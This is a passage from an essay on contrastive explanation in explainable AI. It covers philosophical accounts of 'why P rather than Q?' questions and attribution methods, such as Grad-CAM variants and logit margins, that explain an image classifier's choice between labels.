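- conditional: X<sub>j</sub> ⊥ Y | X<sub>−j</sub>, so the feature tells us nothing more about the outcome once we know the others.

A common marginal method shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions get. If a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values produces records of pregnant men. The model may do badly on these impossible cases, and pregnancy will then look important even if it is unrelated to the outcome. A conditional method avoids this by measuring what pregnancy adds once sex and the other features are known. Several researchers have called the conditional approach an improvement.

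Watson argues that the methods suit different questions. If Jack suspects that the program used his race, he should want a marginal measure, which concerns what the program does with its inputs. If his doctor trusts the program and hopes to learn about the disease from it, she needs a conditional measure. LIME treats features as independent of one another, so it suits Jack's kind of question. By the time Watson wrote, tools of LIME's general type were the most widely used in the field, often by people who wanted explanations of the world.

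He is right that the answers can differ, but I think part of the ambiguity is about which fact is to be explained, rather than which kind of reason is wanted. "Why did the program diagnose the disease?" and "Why does Jack have the disease?" are about different facts. They are easy to confuse when the program is right, because then both facts are true. The husky example avoids this confusion because "Why is this animal a wolf rather than a husky?" presupposes something false, which leaves only the question about the classifier. For a real wolf on snow, both questions have answers. The classifier chose "wolf" because of the snow, while the animal is a wolf because its parents were.

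Causes can even run in opposite directions in the model and the world. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman 2022) gives the example of a flagpole, whose height explains the length of its shadow, and not the other way round. But if a program calculates the height from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun, the length of the shadow explains the program's output. Buijsman therefore defines the explanation of an output by how the output depends on the algorithm's inputs, regardless of what causes what in the world.

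### Whether anything can explain anything

The best-known objection to van Fraassen's relevance relation also began with shadows. In a story van Fraassen told, a man claims he built a tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year, but it later turns out that he wanted its shadow to reach a particular terrace. Van Fraassen concluded that, in this context, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

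Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon accepted in 1987 that there could be such a context, but denied that the story solved the general problem of which way explanations run. Lloyd and Anderson (1993) set out Kitcher and Salmon's argument in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*. The formal theory sets no limit on R, so one could define an R that holds of only one proposition. Then, for any two true propositions, there is a context in which the first is the only explanation of the second, and "almost anything can explain almost anything".

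Kitcher and Salmon asked why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, with astral influence as R. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets would then be a relevant answer. They held that we should reject the question, because astral influence is not a real kind of relevance. For the husky, one could make R "lunar influence" and answer that the moon was full when someone took the photo.

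Lloyd and Anderson, who credit the point to Alan Richardson, reply that van Fraassen did limit R, though not in the formal definition. He wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science at the time determines which factors are possible, and the person's interests only select among them. Van Fraassen would therefore reject the Kennedy question too. Lloyd and Anderson say that Kitcher and Salmon noticed the passage but applied it only to judging answers, although it was meant to rule out questions. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, likewise argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

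Kitcher and Salmon had tried to rule out this reply. According to the abstract of *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (Kitcher and Salmon 1987), any constraint strong enough to stop "anything goes" would commit van Fraassen to an objective virtue of theories beyond fitting what we observe, which he rejects in his philosophy of science. Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can find out which relations are objective only through the theories they accept. A philosopher who believes in objective relevance and one who defers to current science would reject the same questions. That seems to me enough to save van Fraassen's account of how people use explanations, whatever one thinks of his wider philosophy.

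General knowledge of how the program works is less help with a classifier. The program receives only pixels, so the moon can affect the label only through the light in the picture. But this classifier responds to a light background at the bottom of a photo, and a full moon over pale ground might produce one. To find out whether that affected the label, someone would have to darken the ground in a copy of the photo and run the classifier again.

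### Restricting answers to causes

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* builds the restriction into the meaning of "because". "The fact holds because of A" is true only if A was an actual cause of the fact. In simple cases, this means the fact would not have held without A. The definition also has to cover cases where either of two causes would have been enough. For example, if a woman tanned in Rome and also went to a tanning salon, both count as causes of her tan.

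The paper applies this to an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, which van Fraassen had used to argue that the relation between a reason and a fact changes with the context. After a fatal road accident, a physician might give the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake block, and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. On the communication-first account, the relation is the same each time. All four cite parts of one chain of causes, and they choose different parts because their listeners have different decisions to make. A physician who saw the accident and is asked in court whether the driver was distracted should therefore talk about the driver, not about internal injuries.

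The account measures an explanation's value by how much it improves the listener's decision. Suppose an engineer already knows that the classifier labelled the husky "wolf" because of the snow, but not whether to replace the training photos or the early layer of Inception. The right repair scores 1 and the wrong one 0, so guessing gives her an expected score of 0.5. "Because of the snow" leaves that score unchanged, so its value to her is zero. If the photos caused the error, "because only the wolves in the training photos had snow behind them" raises her score to 1, an improvement of 0.5.

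Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide. For such cases, the paper describes a game in which the listener picks one thing to change and wins if this changes the fact being explained. Suppose the output "wolf" requires both snow in the photo and skewed training. Adding or removing snow then works only if the training was skewed, and changing the training works only if there is snow. If 90 per cent of the classifiers someone uses had skewed training and 10 per cent of her photos show snow, changing the snow wins 90 per cent of the time and changing the training wins 10 per cent, so the snow is the better answer. In Alaska the percentages might be reversed, which would make the training the better answer. The rule is to cite the rarer cause when an outcome needs both, and the paper reports that people tend to do this in experiments.

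This is an advance on van Fraassen, who gave examples of how relevance depends on context but no general account of it. The paper concedes that a defender of van Fraassen could also adopt the restriction to causes, so it does not separate the two views. The restriction deals with both the astrological answer and the tower. The owner's wish for a shadow of a certain length came before the tower and so could have caused it, while the shadow itself came after.

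Three of the four answers about the husky meet the causal restriction. The snow and the training photos clearly do, and so does the purpose, because the researchers' intention led them to pick those photos. The fourth answer, "Nothing justifies the label", does not count as an explanation under the account as it stands, because the fact that snow is a poor guide to wolves did nothing to produce the label. The paper leaves non-causal explanations, such as those in mathematics, to future work. A request for justification is arguably not a request for explanation at all, but people do word it as a "why" question. If a tool always answers "why wolf?" with a cause, they will sometimes think that the cause was a good reason. I would keep the restriction for explanations and have the tool treat justification as a separate question.

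The restriction also lets in many causes. If the photographer's alarm clock hadn't gone off, there would have been no photo and so no label "wolf". The alarm clock is therefore a cause of the label, and citing it counts as an explanation, though a nearly useless one. The formal rule for "because" mentions only the fact. When the foil "husky" is added, the alarm clock looks irrelevant, because without it there would have been no label "husky" either.

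## What counts as an answer to "why P rather than Q?"

In 1986 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a test for contrastive answers. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q should name an event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q if Q had happened instead. This test would rule out the photographer's alarm clock as a reason for the label "wolf" rather than "husky". In Lewis's own example, which Miller quotes, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. If he had gone to Oxford instead, that invitation presumably would not have been part of the history of his visit.

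### Two tests for a difference

Peter Lipton's *difference condition* (1990) looks similar to Lewis's test. To meet it, an answer must name something that caused P, and no corresponding event may have occurred among the events that ended without Q. Lipton's condition uses the actual history, whereas Lewis's test uses an imagined one in which Q happened.

The tests would disagree if Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford, since he had been invited to both. Lipton's condition correctly rejects the answer, because it requires the corresponding event, an invitation from Oxford, to be absent.

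A lot depends on what "corresponding" means. One invitation clearly corresponds to another, and if black breast feathers led to the label "crow", white breast feathers are the obvious counterpart for "magpie". A counterpart to bare branches in the background is harder to identify.

Germund Hesslow had developed a related idea in the 1980s, using comparisons between objects. Suppose a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, but nobody would mention that. On Hesslow's account, a cause explains why this barn burned and others didn't if it meets two conditions:

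- if the other barns had had the same cause, they would have burned too; and
- if this barn had not had it, this barn would not have burned.

Oxygen fails the first condition, because the other barns had oxygen and did not burn. The cigarette meets both conditions, provided the other barns also had dry hay and no sprinklers.

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that both the question and the answer need a contrast. "Because he was hungry" can explain why Adam ate the apple rather than leaving it, with the stress on "hungry". If the question is why Adam, rather than someone else, ate it, the stress falls on "he", and the answer implies that nobody else was hungry.

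Identifying the contrast helps with an old puzzle about irrelevant details. "This salt dissolved because a wizard had hexed it" is a bad explanation because it suggests that unhexed salt would not have dissolved. But if a wizard's apprentice mistakes hexed salt for silicon dioxide and asks why it is dissolving, "Because it is hexed salt" is a good answer, since the implied contrast is with silicon dioxide. Similarly, "because the bird is black" explains "crow rather than magpie" only if "black" means black all over rather than black and white.

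### One question or two

In 1988 Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" is an ordinary request to explain one longer fact, "P and not Q", because the question presupposes that P is true and Q is false. Gijsbers groups Temple with a later philosopher, Carroll, under what he calls the conjunctive theory, which treats the question as two separate requests, "why P?" and "why not Q?". If that theory were right, an explanation tool would only need to explain the label "crow" and, separately, the absence of "magpie".

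Lipton replied that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. In his example, his preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* one night rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. Carroll answered that it was implausible to deny that the preference explains why Lipton went to *Jumpers*.

Gijsbers sides with Lipton here, and his reason is persuasive. A preference only ranks the options. Someone might hate contemporary plays and loathe older ones even more. That would explain the choice of *Jumpers* over *Candide*, but it would be a bizarre explanation of going to the theatre at all. Asking "why *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*?" lets the other person assume that it was one of the two. A defender of the conjunctive theory could add this permission to the two requests, but then they become the same request, because once we assume that it was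 one play or the other, explaining why it was *Jumpers* also explains why it wasn't *Candide*.

Lipton also thought that a contrast can be harder to explain than the fact alone. Kate's good essay might explain why she won a prize, but not why she won it rather than Frank, if his essay was good too. Gijsbers disagrees, arguing that if Frank's essay may have been just as good, Kate's good essay doesn't explain why she won the prize either.

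### Whether every explanation needs a foil

Gijsbers concludes that all explanations are contrastive. When a question has no obvious foil, he reads "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?". On this reading, "why crow rather than aeroplane?" is never harder to answer than "why crow?", because an answer that rules out every other label also rules out "aeroplane".

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubted whether causal explanations are always contrastive. He also suggested that, even if they are, traditional theories of explanation can handle them, so the new theories are interesting but unnecessary. However, the same article also lists Ruben among those who hold that all causal questions are contrastive. The theatre example counts against Ruben's second point, at least if the traditional theory explains P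 and not-Q separately.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, gives two examples from machine learning. Someone might ask why a program made a certain decision about them, with no alternative in mind. If the program is a simple formula with a few variables, writing out the formula answers the question completely. Or they might ask which data about them the program used. This isn't a why-question, but Räz counts the answer as a partial explanation because the data helped to determine the decision.

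Gijsbers could reply that the first question has "any other decision" as its foil, which makes this part of the dispute largely about wording. Räz's other point, that fixing a contrast excludes some answers and these may be the ones that matter, has more practical importance. If someone asks what they would have to change to get a different decision from the same program, they will never learn from the answer that the program was a poor choice. Räz would want people to be able to ask why the organisation used this program rather than another. As he says, that question is also contrastive, but it contrasts programs, so a tool that only lets users pick a second label can't answer it.

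### Causal models and interventions

Miller turned Lipton's condition into a precise definition using the causal models of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In these models, *exogenous* variables get their values from outside the model, and each *endogenous* variable gets its value from its own rule inside the model. A *situation* is a model together with a value for every exogenous variable, and it determines the value of every endogenous variable.

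In Miller's model of his imaginary arthropod classifier, the exogenous variable is the kind of animal in the image. It sets the values of five features, and a rule turns those features into a label. The rule follows this table, and any combination that isn't in the table is labelled "unknown".

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings | Differences from "bee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
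| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 | – |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 | 3 |
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 | 5 |

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, ignores the rule that would normally determine it, and recalculates whatever depends on it. This differs from learning the value. If you learned that an insect in the table had two wings, you could conclude that it had no stinger. But if you intervene to give the bee two wings, it keeps its stinger, because nothing in the model makes stingers depend on wings.

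Halpern and Pearl use interventions to define an *actual cause*. In the simplified version that Miller adopts, a set of values is an actual cause of a fact if:

1. the values and the fact both hold in the situation;
2. changing those values, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, would make the fact false; and
3. no smaller part of the set would do.

For an image labelled "bee", each of the five features is an actual cause by itself. For example, changing the number of legs to eight gives a combination that isn't in the table, so the label becomes "unknown". An answer to "why bee?" that listed every actual cause would therefore mention all five features.

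### "Bee" rather than "fly"

Miller's contrastive cause is a pair, ⟨X = *x*, X = *y*⟩. The first half gives the actual value of one or more variables, and the second half the value that the foil would have needed. For "why bee rather than fly?", with the number of wings as X, the pair is ⟨wings = 4, wings = 2⟩. The pair must meet five conditions, which are listed below for this example.

1. **X = *x* is at least part of an actual cause of the fact.** Having four wings is an actual cause of "bee".
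2. **The foil is false.** The program did not output "fly".
3. **Interventions could produce a situation in which the foil is true and X = *y* is at least part of its cause.** If we removed the stinger and set the wings to two, the program would output "fly", and having two wings would be one of the causes.
4. **The two halves have no values in common.** Four is not two. This is Lipton's difference condition, and it excludes the legs, since bees and flies both have six.
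5. **X is as large as possible.** No larger set of variables that includes X meets the first four conditions.

The stinger qualifies in the same way, so there are two contrastive causes. If the foil is "beetle", the number of eyes is also a contrastive cause. If the foil is "spider", all five features differ, so the contrast does not shorten the answer. The answer is short only when the foil resembles the fact, as it usually does.

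Under these conditions, a value corresponds to another value of the same variable, so four wings correspond to two wings. The third condition excludes impossible foils such as "octopus", because no intervention on the features could make this program output that label.

The table also supports Lipton's reply to Temple. The fact that the animal in the image has five eyes is enough to explain why the label is "bee" rather than "beetle", but that fact alone can't explain why the label is "bee", because a fly has five eyes too.

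Changing a contrastive cause may not be enough to change the label to the foil. If we give the bee two wings and change nothing else, it has six legs, a stinger, five compound eyes and two wings. No row of the table matches, so the program outputs "unknown". "Because it has four wings, where a fly has two" is still a true answer, but to get the label "fly" we would also have to remove the stinger.

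The program is stricter than a person would be. Mittelstadt and colleagues use a version of the same example, in which someone believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If they learned that it really has three wings, they would probably assume it was a bee that had lost one, but if they learned that it has two, they might well decide it is a fly. Many image classifiers have no "unknown" label, so changing one feature could produce the foil, some third label or no change.

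Miller has a theorem that setting the variables in every contrastive cause to their second values at once makes the foil true and the fact false. This holds for every pair of labels in the table. He presents the theorem as a counterpart to Hesslow's requirement that the same causes should have the same effect elsewhere.

As stated, though, the theorem fails for some other programs. Suppose a program outputs "magpie" if the breast or the shoulders are white, but not both, and "crow" otherwise. An all-black bird gets "crow". Turning only the breast or only the shoulders white would give "magpie", so both features are contrastive causes under the five conditions. But turning both white gives "crow" again. The theorem needs to be restricted to differences that belong to the same way of reaching the foil. The problem doesn't come up in the arthropod table because each label has only one row.

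For Miller, a cause is an explanation only if it tells the listener something new. He represents what she knows as the set of situations she considers possible. Someone who knows the whole table and sees the label "bee" can work out all five features, because only one row has that label, so there is nothing left to explain to her. Most users of a classifier, though, can see the insect but don't know the program's rules. Miller therefore gives a more general definition, in which an explanation can also state part of the rules. For these users, the answer might be that under the program's rules, a bee has four wings and a stinger, and a fly has two wings and no stinger.

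### Two outputs that both occurred

Miller's second type of question compares two real outputs, such as "why did this image get 'bee' when that one got 'fly'?" He took this distinction from Petri Ylikoski, who argued that philosophers had treated two kinds of contrast as one. A fact and its foil are rival outcomes of a single process, so they can't both occur. But if Smith has paresis and Jones doesn't, there are two processes, one in each man, and both men could have fallen ill. Ylikoski held that people use a surrogate such as Jones because the explanation is simpler when they only have to find the difference between the two cases.

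Gijsbers draws much the same distinction by counting how often an answer uses a general rule. To explain why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, we apply the rule about untreated syphilis twice, once to show why Smith got it and once to show why Jones didn't. If only one person can win an essay prize, one use of the rule "the best essay wins" explains why Jones won rather than Smith. Gijsbers thinks Lipton and Carroll disagreed partly because neither distinguished the two kinds. Carroll often used examples like the paresis case, which do split into two explanations, so the conjunctive theory looked right.

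The separation also simplifies the definition. Miller can drop the third condition, which involves an imagined situation, because the second output actually happened. He requires that X = *x* be part of a cause of the first output, that X = *y* be part of a cause of the second, that the two have no values in common, and that X be as large as possible. For one image labelled "bee" and another labelled "fly", the answer is again the stinger and the wings. The definition excludes any differences between the images that had no effect on the labels.

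The two outputs can also come from different versions of a program, and the answer may then cite a changed rule as well as changed values. Miller imagines a five-legged bee that one version classifies as "unknown". A later version, which also reads labels people have added to the images, classifies it as "bee". The answer cites the new rule for the output and the added label "bee".

Miller extends his definition to cases where the program changed but the output stayed the same. It gives an odd result there, because a definition built to find differences isn't well suited to explaining a similarity. In his example, one step of the calculation used to take the larger of two numbers, P and Q, and now takes P. With P at 1 and Q at 0, both versions give 1. Under this definition, the explanation is the change to that step. But someone who asks why the output is still the same would surely rather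 hear that P was 1 both times and that Q was too small to matter.

### The logic-based framework

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, count what the two cases have in common as part of the answer. They describe each label by a *class formula*, a logical statement that is true of exactly the inputs that get the label. To explain a contrast, they look for three more formulas: θ for what is special about the fact, θ′ for what is special about the foil, and χ for what the two share.

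They begin with the comparison of two real objects. Let S and S′ describe the objects, and let φ and ψ be the class formulas for their labels. The symbol ⊨ means "guarantees", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The three formulas must satisfy:

- S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ φ ∧ ¬ψ
- S′ ⊨ θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬φ ∧ ψ

θ and χ are true of the first object and together guarantee that it gets the first label and not the second. θ′ and χ do the same for the second object, with the labels swapped. The three formulas must also be as short as possible in total, with ties going to the longest χ.

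For a bee and a fly from Miller's table, θ would be "a stinger and four wings", θ′ would be "no stinger and two wings", and χ would be "six legs and five compound eyes". Miller's definition leaves out χ. Geibinger and colleagues include χ because the label depends on it, even though it doesn't separate the two insects. In their own example, "cannot fly" doesn't help to tell a cat from a dog, but an explanation may need it to exclude crows.

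Two definitions have been proposed for what counts as an answer to "why P rather than Q?" about a single object, and they can give different answers. Suppose a program labels a bird "pelican" if it has a pouch under its beak. It labels a bird "seagull" if it has no pouch, is under a metre in size, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird is large and white, with a pouch, webbed feet and no grey on its wing.

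| Definition | What it looks for | Answer to "why pelican rather than seagull?" |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual contrastive explanation | The shortest reasons for the two labels | It has a pouch. With no pouch, a small body and a grey wing, it would be a seagull. |
| Counterfactual difference | The smallest change to this bird | It has a pouch and is large. With no pouch and a small body, it would be a seagull. |

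The first answer mentions a grey wing only because "grey wing" is shorter than "white body and webbed feet". This bird already has a white body and webbed feet, so it could become a "seagull" without any change to its wing. The first answer might satisfy someone who wants to know how the program tells the two labels apart, but someone who wants to know how close this bird came to being a "seagull" needs the second. When the description of the object is complete and the foil is "any other label", the second definition gives a smallest set of features whose change alters the label. Other researchers had already studied such sets.

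The framework also covers questions about labels in general, such as "what is the difference between a pelican and a seagull, according to this program?". Geibinger and colleagues call a property a *strong contrast* if everything with the first label has it and nothing with the second label does. Having a pouch is a strong contrast between "pelican" and "seagull". A *weak contrast* is true of everything with the first label but not of everything with the second. Being small is a weak contrast between "seagull" and "pelican", because every seagull must be small but a pelican can be any size. Miller's definitions compare particular outputs and have no equivalent.

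Miller criticised an earlier model of contrastive explanation, published by Kean in 1998, for using propositional logic, which deals in "and", "or" and "not", rather than a logic of causes. This problem is less serious for a fixed classifier, because the class formulas mention only the program's inputs and can't bring in anything else, such as a falling barometer or the name of the file.

Computing the answers is a bigger problem. Geibinger and colleagues prove that most versions of their task are Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Roughly, this means that a computer has to search through possible explanations, and checking each one can require searching through all possible inputs. For the two definitions in the pelican example, they prove this only for a simplified form.

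Geibinger and colleagues tried the method on three decision trees, which classify things by a short series of yes-or-no tests. They trained the trees on types of iris, wine and glass, and explained one object from each. The iris tree had labelled one flower "versicolor" rather than "virginica". The program's answer was that the petals were between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and no more than 1.65 cm wide, and that wider petals would have made the label "virginica". According to the formulas in their results, making the petals longer than 4.75 cm, with the other tests unchanged, would have left the label at "versicolor", although they write in their discussion that longer petals would have changed it to "virginica".

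None of the three objects had more than seven yes-or-no features. A photo contains far more pixel values, and nobody has a short class formula for "crow" in terms of them.

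## Tests on classifiers that score the evidence for one label against another

Researchers usually base contrastive explanations of a photo's label on the logits instead of a formula. For example, subtracting the magpie logit from the crow logit gives the *margin*, which measures how strongly the classifier favours crow over magpie. A method that divides a logit among the parts of a photo can usually divide the margin in the same way, which shows how much each part contributes to the difference between the two logits rather than to the crow logit alone.

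### One logit or the difference between two

Suppose a classifier's logits depend on just two features of a bird, and each feature adds a fixed amount to each logit. The figures are invented.

| Feature | Added to "crow" | Added to "magpie" | Added to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Plumage | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

For the question "why crow?", an accurate attribution of the crow logit gives the beak a score of 3.0 and the plumage 1.0. But the beak raises the magpie logit almost as much, so for "why crow rather than magpie?", an accurate attribution gives the plumage 2.0 and the beak 0.1.

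Attributing a single logit is equivalent to comparing the label with a foil that none of the features affect. For example, if neither the beak nor the plumage affects the logit for "aeroplane", dividing the margin of "crow" over "aeroplane" between them gives 3.0 for the beak and 1.0 for the plumage, the same values as attributing the "crow" logit alone. Few people who ask about a bird have such a foil in mind.

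The subtraction needs signed values, but a basic saliency map leaves out the signs. With only absolute values, the plumage would get 1.0 for both labels, and subtracting one map from the other would leave 0 for the feature that matters most. Subtracting the logits first and then computing the map is safer.

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives another reason to be wary of single logits. If the beak contributed 10 more to every label's logit, the softmax probabilities, and so the classifier's labels, would stay the same, because only the differences between logits affect them. An attribution of the crow logit would then give the beak 13 and the plumage 1, while the attribution of the margin wouldn't change.

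The husky classifier doesn't have this problem because it produces a single score. Wang and Wang show that such a score plays the same role as the difference between two logits.

### What the softmax already subtracts

An attribution can also start from a label's probability instead of its logit. The logarithm of the softmax probability of label *c* is

log p<sub>c</sub> = z<sub>c</sub> − log Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>z<sub>k</sub></sup>

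where z<sub>k</sub> is the logit of label *k* and the sum covers every label. The gradient, written ∇, is the list of derivatives with respect to each part of the input. Differentiating both sides gives

∇log p<sub>c</sub> = ∇z<sub>c</sub> − Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub>∇z<sub>k</sub>

The sum is an average of all the labels' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. It includes label *c* itself, and collecting the two terms for *c* gives

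∇log p<sub>c</sub> = (1 − p<sub>c</sub>) [∇z<sub>c</sub> − Σ<sub>k≠c</sub> α<sub>k</sub>∇z<sub>k</sub>], with α<sub>k</sub> = p<sub>k</sub> / (1 − p<sub>c</sub>)

The weights α add up to 1, so the bracket compares the label with a weighted mixture of all its rivals. The factor in front is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't affect which parts of the photo stand out. Wang and Wang call the bracket the *weighted contrast*. They show that several other attribution methods also produce a weighted contrast when applied to the probability.

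If the invented classifier has a third label, "aeroplane", with a logit of 0 that neither feature affects, the probabilities are about 88 per cent for "crow", 11 per cent for "magpie" and 2 per cent for "aeroplane". "Magpie" has 87 per cent of the two rivals' combined probability, so the beak scores 3.0 − 0.87 × 2.9, or about 0.5, and the plumage scores 1.0 + 0.87, or about 1.9. The plumage scores higher, although nobody mentioned a magpie, because "magpie" is the closest rival. This would be a poor answer for someone who had the aeroplane in mind, because the beak matters more in that comparison.

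Once the user names a foil, the method gives the same result whether it starts from logits or log-probabilities. Both log-probabilities contain the same sum over all the labels, which cancels, so log p<sub>crow</sub> − log p<sub>magpie</sub> equals the margin.

If the user names no foil, it does matter whether a method explains the logit or the probability, and Wang and Wang complain that researchers rarely say which they chose. Classifiers written with PyTorch, a popular programming library, usually leave out the softmax step, so common explanation tools often attribute the logit, even when they use a method designed for the probability. Two people could run the same method on the same photo without realizing that one is explaining the logit and the other the probability.

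### Heatmaps for a chosen foil

Much of the work on images builds on Grad-CAM, a heatmap method from 2017. The later layers of an image network produce a stack of small grids, each with high values where some pattern appears in the photo. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly a label's logit responds to each grid on average, adds the grids using those averages as weights, and enlarges the result to cover the photo.

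Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, kept these steps but replaced the logit with a loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They used the loss the network would have if the foil were the correct label. With the usual loss for classifiers, that is −log p<sub>Q</sub>, where Q is the foil, and its gradient is

Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub>∇z<sub>k</sub> − ∇z<sub>Q</sub>

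If the network gives its own label P a probability close to 1, the sum is close to ∇z<sub>P</sub>, so the whole expression is close to the gradient of the margin z<sub>P</sub> − z<sub>Q</sub>. If the network is less certain, other labels also affect the comparison.

For a photo of a spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM highlights the bird's body. With "flamingo" as the foil, the contrastive version highlights the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in a flamingo. For a photo of a bull-mastiff, with "boxer", another dog breed, as the foil, it highlights the snout.

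Most other foils make little difference to the map. Prabhushankar and colleagues computed maps for the bull-mastiff photo against all 999 possible ImageNet foils. A majority highlighted the dog's face, which answers "rather than a golf ball?" and "rather than a minibus?" equally well. As with Miller's arthropods, the foil narrows the answer mainly when it resembles the fact.

The method also works on a network that outputs a number. One such network rates image quality and gave a compressed picture of a lighthouse 0.58 out of 1. The map for "why 0.58 rather than 0.75?" marks the distortion in the lighthouse. If the foil is a perfect score of 1, the map also marks the cliff and parts of the sky.

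All of this evidence consists of pictures. A highlighted neck looks right to anyone who knows what a flamingo looks like, but Prabhushankar and colleagues did not change the highlighted parts and rerun the network to check that it relied on them.

Wang and Wang ran such tests. In one example, a classifier gave a photo of a black-footed albatross a probability of 73 per cent for "northern fulmar" and 22 per cent for "black-footed albatross". Ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both labels. They then blurred the parts that the albatross map marked as evidence against "albatross". This should have made "albatross" more likely, but its probability fell to 1 per cent. When they did the same with a weighted-contrast map, the probability rose to 84 per cent.

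They repeated the test on photos of 200 bird species, using only the photos whose second most likely label had a probability above 10 per cent. The table shows the second label's average share of the top two labels' combined probability.

| What they left unblurred | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photo | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Only the parts counted for the second label | 0.41 | 0.78 |
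| Only the parts counted against it | 0.42 | 0.14 |

With ordinary Grad-CAM, the parts for and against the second label raised its share by almost the same amount, so the map did not help explain the choice between the two labels. With the weighted-contrast map, the share moved in the right direction both times. This map also did better on photos of aircraft, food, flowers and cars.

The test measures a choice between two labels, so it suits the weighted contrast better than an ordinary map, which describes only one label. Wang and Wang accept that both kinds of map are useful. In their experiments, attributing the logit was better for locating the object, while attributing the probability was better for separating the labels.

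They also compared other ways of combining the rivals. Giving every rival equal weight, as a method from 2018 did, hardly changed the map, since most of the 199 other species had little to do with the photo. Counting only the strongest rival made the maps for the top two labels exact opposites and ignored the third label. They regard this as a loss of information, which it is if the question is "why this label and no other?", but a third label would only distract someone who asks "why crow rather than magpie?"

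A later variant, *Finer-CAM* (2025), replaces the label's logit in methods like Grad-CAM with that logit minus the logit of a similar label. Users can choose how much of the similar label's logit to subtract, starting from none. Intermediate settings are hard to interpret. In the invented example, subtracting half of the magpie's figures gives the beak a score of 1.55 and the plumage 1.5. These scores don't answer either "why crow?" or "why crow rather than magpie?" well.

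### Grouping the labels a network confuses

When the user hasn't named a foil, the method has to choose one. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, list the foils used in earlier work: all the other labels together, any other label, the second most likely label, one picked by the user, or the prediction of a smaller network. They propose instead using the labels that the network tends to confuse with the fact.

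Their main example is a photo for which ResNet50, a widely used image network, gave these probabilities:

| Label | Probability | Confusion cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Cello | 0.839 | bowed instruments |
| Acoustic guitar | 0.081 | plucked instruments |
| Banjo | 0.036 | plucked instruments |
| Violin | 0.021 | bowed instruments |
| Electric guitar | 0.008 | plucked instruments |

The cluster names are added here for convenience. The five labels come from two different objects in the photo. "Cello" and "violin" are alternative labels for one object, and the other three are alternative labels for the other. The answer to "Why cello rather than guitar?" is therefore simply that the photo also contains something that looks like a cello. Answering "Why cello rather than violin?" requires identifying what about that object led the network to score "cello" above "violin".

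The softmax weighting doesn't make this distinction. Among the alternatives to "cello", it would give "acoustic guitar" half the weight (0.081 / 0.161) and "violin" only 13 per cent.

To find the clusters, Xie and colleagues ran ResNet50 on the ImageNet training photos and listed the top labels for each. They treated each list as a short document and used an algorithm that groups words found in the same documents. The clusters reflect which labels the network mixes up rather than what the words mean. "Screwdriver" and "syringe" are close together, although they are far apart in WordNet, the dictionary-like database from which ImageNet takes its labels. "Computer keyboard" and "mouse" share a cluster because they often appear in the same photo.

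The method then builds the explanation in two stages. First, it computes a logit for each cluster, log Σ e<sup>z</sup> over the cluster's labels, and uses it to produce a heatmap. It subtracts the heatmap for the other clusters and sets negative values to zero, which shows which object the cluster refers to. Second, within that region, it subtracts the violin heatmap from the cello heatmap, and vice versa. The bottom of the instrument's body supported "cello", and the middle of the strings supported "violin".

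The researchers tested the method on 10,000 ImageNet photos by deleting the pixels highlighted in each heatmap, brightest first. If a heatmap shows what favours "cello" over "violin", the deletions should quickly lower the probability of "cello" and raise that of "violin". The researchers calculated P(cello) × (1 − P(violin)) as pixels were deleted and measured the area under the resulting curve, so lower scores are better. With ResNet50 and Grad-CAM, the two-stage method scored 0.00578, compared with 0.00754 for a separate heatmap for each label and 0.00719 for contrasting each label with all the others at once. The improvement is partly due to the measure, which compares a label only with others in its cluster, as only the two-stage method does.

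Xie and colleagues also tested 120 students, half of them postgraduates taking a machine-learning course and half first-year undergraduates with no experience of training networks. The students saw a photo with two heatmaps and had to match them to two labels. Each student saw heatmaps from only one method.

| Method | Postgraduates correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|
| A separate heatmap for each label | 45% | 40% |
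| SCOUT, an earlier contrastive method | 57% | 51% |
| Two-stage method | 83% | 75% |

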